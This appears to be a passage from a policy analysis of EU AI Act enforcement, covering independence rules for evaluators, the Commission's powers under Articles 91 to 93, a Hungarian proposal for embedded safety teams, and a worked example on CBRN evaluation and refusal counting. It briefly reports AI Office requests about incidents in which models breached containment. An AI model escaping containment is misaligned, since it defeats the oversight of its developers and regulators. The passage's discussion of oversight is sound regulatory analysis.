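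When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to run evaluations for the Commission

Each expert must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The words "any other provider" cover ties to the provider's rivals, which the Code leaves out. But the Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint someone who consulted for a rival six months ago.

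The 12 months are short by the standards of other EU agencies. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the last three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests going back five years.

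Uuk proposed delaying such rules. People could come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest from the previous 12 months would be excluded. This is a sensible way to handle a shortage, since it relaxes the rule only for a fixed period.

He also wanted experts to wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider, to keep them from writing favorable reports in the hope of being hired. The final rules on experts don't require this wait. An expert could receive a job offer a week after finishing the evaluation without breaching the duty to remain independent, though negotiating for the job during the evaluation would probably breach it.

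When a provider objects that an expert does not meet the criteria, the Commission may end the appointment only if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove it. This prevents providers from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every expert, but it also means that a provider with a reasonable but unproven suspicion must accept the expert.

### Articles 91 to 93

The AI Act gives the Commission, and thus the AI Office, three main powers over providers of general-purpose models. These powers normally build on one another.

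Under Article 91, the AI Office can request documents and information. A provider that ignores a request, or sends incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine. For Model Reports, this power is the closest equivalent of Article 5(3)(c) of the EIA Directive, but under the Directive a developer who does not answer mainly risks losing its consent.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the information it received is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. It can also have the provider switch off logging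 where necessary, a protection that private evaluators can get only by contract.

The regulation doesn't mention helpful-only versions, although Uuk had asked the Commission to make clear that it could test models without their safeguards. But it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Constant refusals would be such a constraint in a dangerous-capability test, so the Commission has a good argument for requesting the helpful-only version.

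Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

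### The first requests and the rules on proceedings

The AI Office used Article 91 quickly. Its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, did not find them as simple as the title suggests. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He now thinks the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

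In the autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about recent loss-of-control incidents, to which the scientific panel contributed questions. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. Some Chinese companies have also received requests, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

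Asking about every case was wise, because the AI Office could miss incidents if it asked only about those it had read about. The MEP Brando Benifei complained in July that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a corporate blog. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. Such a report may be the only way to find out that an answer was incomplete.

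To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing and can see the documents cited in the findings. The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings, so it can ask a provider questions without planning to fine it.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only before it opens proceedings. It needs a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. Uuk had called the timing limit arbitrary and asked for explicit confirmation that interim measures can apply to models already on sale. The final text does not confirm this, but it introduces the example of keeping a model off the market with "including", which suggests that other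 measures are possible.

### Hungary's proposal

Hungary would like EU experts to be involved much earlier. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU telecoms ministers. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could take part as companies develop and test their models. It would assess risks and could slow or stop development of any model it considered too risky. Tanács argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

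The Commission can already ask for employee-level access, but it needs a separate decision for each evaluation. A permanent team would see problems that arise months before release, which a Model Report might not mention. The power to stop development would be a much bigger change, because under Article 93 the Commission can take a model off the EU market but can't stop a company in California from training one.

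Staffing would be a more immediate problem, because putting a team as large as METR's at Anthropic in each of ten providers would take more people than the AI Office's entire safety team. A team that took part in development and testing could also have to defend decisions it had helped to make. The EIA Directive's rule for authorities that are also developers would be a good model, so the officials who examine the Model Report should not belong to the team inside the company or answer to that team's head.

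### A worked example: no CBRN evaluator

Suppose a provider has released a new flagship model and sent the AI Office its Model Report. The CBRN section is only a page long. In it, the provider says that it searched for an external evaluator, found nobody qualified and considered the resulting uncertainty. Its internal team gave the model 200 difficult biology tasks. The model completed 70 of them, or 35 percent, which is well below the provider's limit of 50 percent.

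Someone who understands evaluations would notice two things. There are no chemical, radiological or nuclear tasks, and the report does not explain what happened in the other 130 biology tasks. The AI Office could start with a request under Article 91 for:

- the records of the search, including the terms that the provider offered to candidates
- the names and qualifications of the people who ran the tests
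- the version of the model that they used
- the result of every task, including refusals
- any tests for the three missing subjects, or the reasons for leaving them out
- the calculation that shows how the lack of an outside test affected the decision to release

Suppose the answer is that the team tested the ordinary version, which failed 50 tasks and refused 80. The provider counted the refusals as failures. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI did the opposite for GPT-6 Astra and treated refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. She regards this as a choice about which error to prefer, and the numbers show how much depends on it:

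| How the provider counts the 80 refusals | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 70 ÷ 200 | 35 percent |
| Not at all | 70 ÷ 120 | 58 percent |
| As successes | 150 ÷ 200 | 75 percent |

Only the first method keeps the model below the limit. None of the methods is dishonest, but a reader who knew only the 35 percent figure would have had no reason to worry. Before the request, the page merely looked thin. The AI Office now has a real reason to doubt the model, although no one there has run a test.

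The AI Office could now invite the provider to repeat the 80 tasks with the helpful-only version. This would be the quickest way to settle the matter, and a provider confident in its model would probably agree. If the provider refused, or if the AI Office did not trust the provider's team to do the work, the Commission could run an evaluation under Article 92. It could appoint a biologist from the panel and someone experienced in eliciting what models can do, request the helpful-only version and have logging switched off. The experts would need a secure place to work, since a successful test would produce dangerous instructions.

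The gap on nuclear weapons would be much harder to fill, because neither a place on the panel nor a contract with the Commission gives anyone clearance to see a government's files. The AI Office might have to ask a Member State with suitable experts for help, or accept a test that uses harmless substitutes.

Suppose the helpful-only version completes 60 of the 80 tasks. The total is then 130 out of 200, or 65 percent, well above the provider's limit. The model on sale may still be safe enough, because its safeguards refused those tasks. But the provider now has to rely on the safeguards, so the AI Office should ask how well they withstand attempts to get around them. If they are weak, the Commission would have a strong case under Article 93 for requiring better safeguards, or for restricting the model until the provider has them.

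A binding commitment might be the most useful outcome. The provider could promise to have an independent evaluator test the model for CBRN risks within, say, four months, and to restrict access to the model if the test isn't done by then. The failed search for an evaluator would then only have delayed the test.

The Commission would need to be careful with interim measures and fines. A fine requires an infringement of the Act, not just of the Code, so the missing evaluator would not be enough on its own. The Commission would have to argue that the provider's whole evaluation fell short of the state of the art that Article 55 requires. Three missing subjects and 80 unexplained refusals would be good evidence for this.

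### The same problem with bats

Suppose that the developer of the wind farm on the ridge submits its EIA report in October. The chapter on bats is also a page long. A surveyor walked the ridge with a bat detector on two nights in September, heard few bats and concluded that the turbines would have no significant effect on them.

An authority with access to a bat specialist would find the weaknesses quickly. The survey covered only two nights in one month, but bats use different places at different times of year. The detector also picked up only bats flying near the ground, far below the turbine blades. The authority would use Article 5(3)(c) to ask for recordings from spring to autumn, including some at blade height, the locations of nearby roosts, and a new estimate of how many bats the turbines would kill.

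If the developer does not supply the data, the authority can refuse consent without carrying out its own survey or showing that the turbines are dangerous to bats. It should not grant consent on condition that somebody does the surveys later, because the Directive requires the assessment to come before consent. If the new data showed that many bats feed on the ridge on calm summer nights, the authority could require the developer to stop the turbines at those times and monitor the results.

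An authority without access to a specialist might have accepted the page unchanged, because two nights of fieldwork and a clear conclusion look reasonable to someone who has never surveyed bats. The 35 percent figure has the same effect on someone who has never asked what a model does when it refuses.

| | AI Office and the CBRN section | Authority and the bat chapter |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Request under Article 91 | Request under Article 5(3)(c) |
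| Who can help | Scientific panel, contractors, national experts | Nature agency, consultant, another authority's ecologist |
| Who does the missing work | Provider, or the Commission's experts | Developer |
| What the public body must show to act | For risk-reduction measures, serious concern based on an evaluation | That it lacks information it needs for its conclusion |
| Strongest response | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Refusal of consent |
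| In the meantime | People use the model | Nobody builds the turbines |

Delay also harms the developer, but not the provider of an AI model. The developer can't finish the bat surveys before the following autumn and has to wait for them. The AI Office might need four weeks for its request, four to appoint experts and arrange access, four for the tests and two to analyse the results. These are guesses, but they add up to more than three months. By then the provider may well have released its next model, so the AI Office should ask the provider the same CBRN questions about each new model as soon as it's released, without waiting to close the earlier case.
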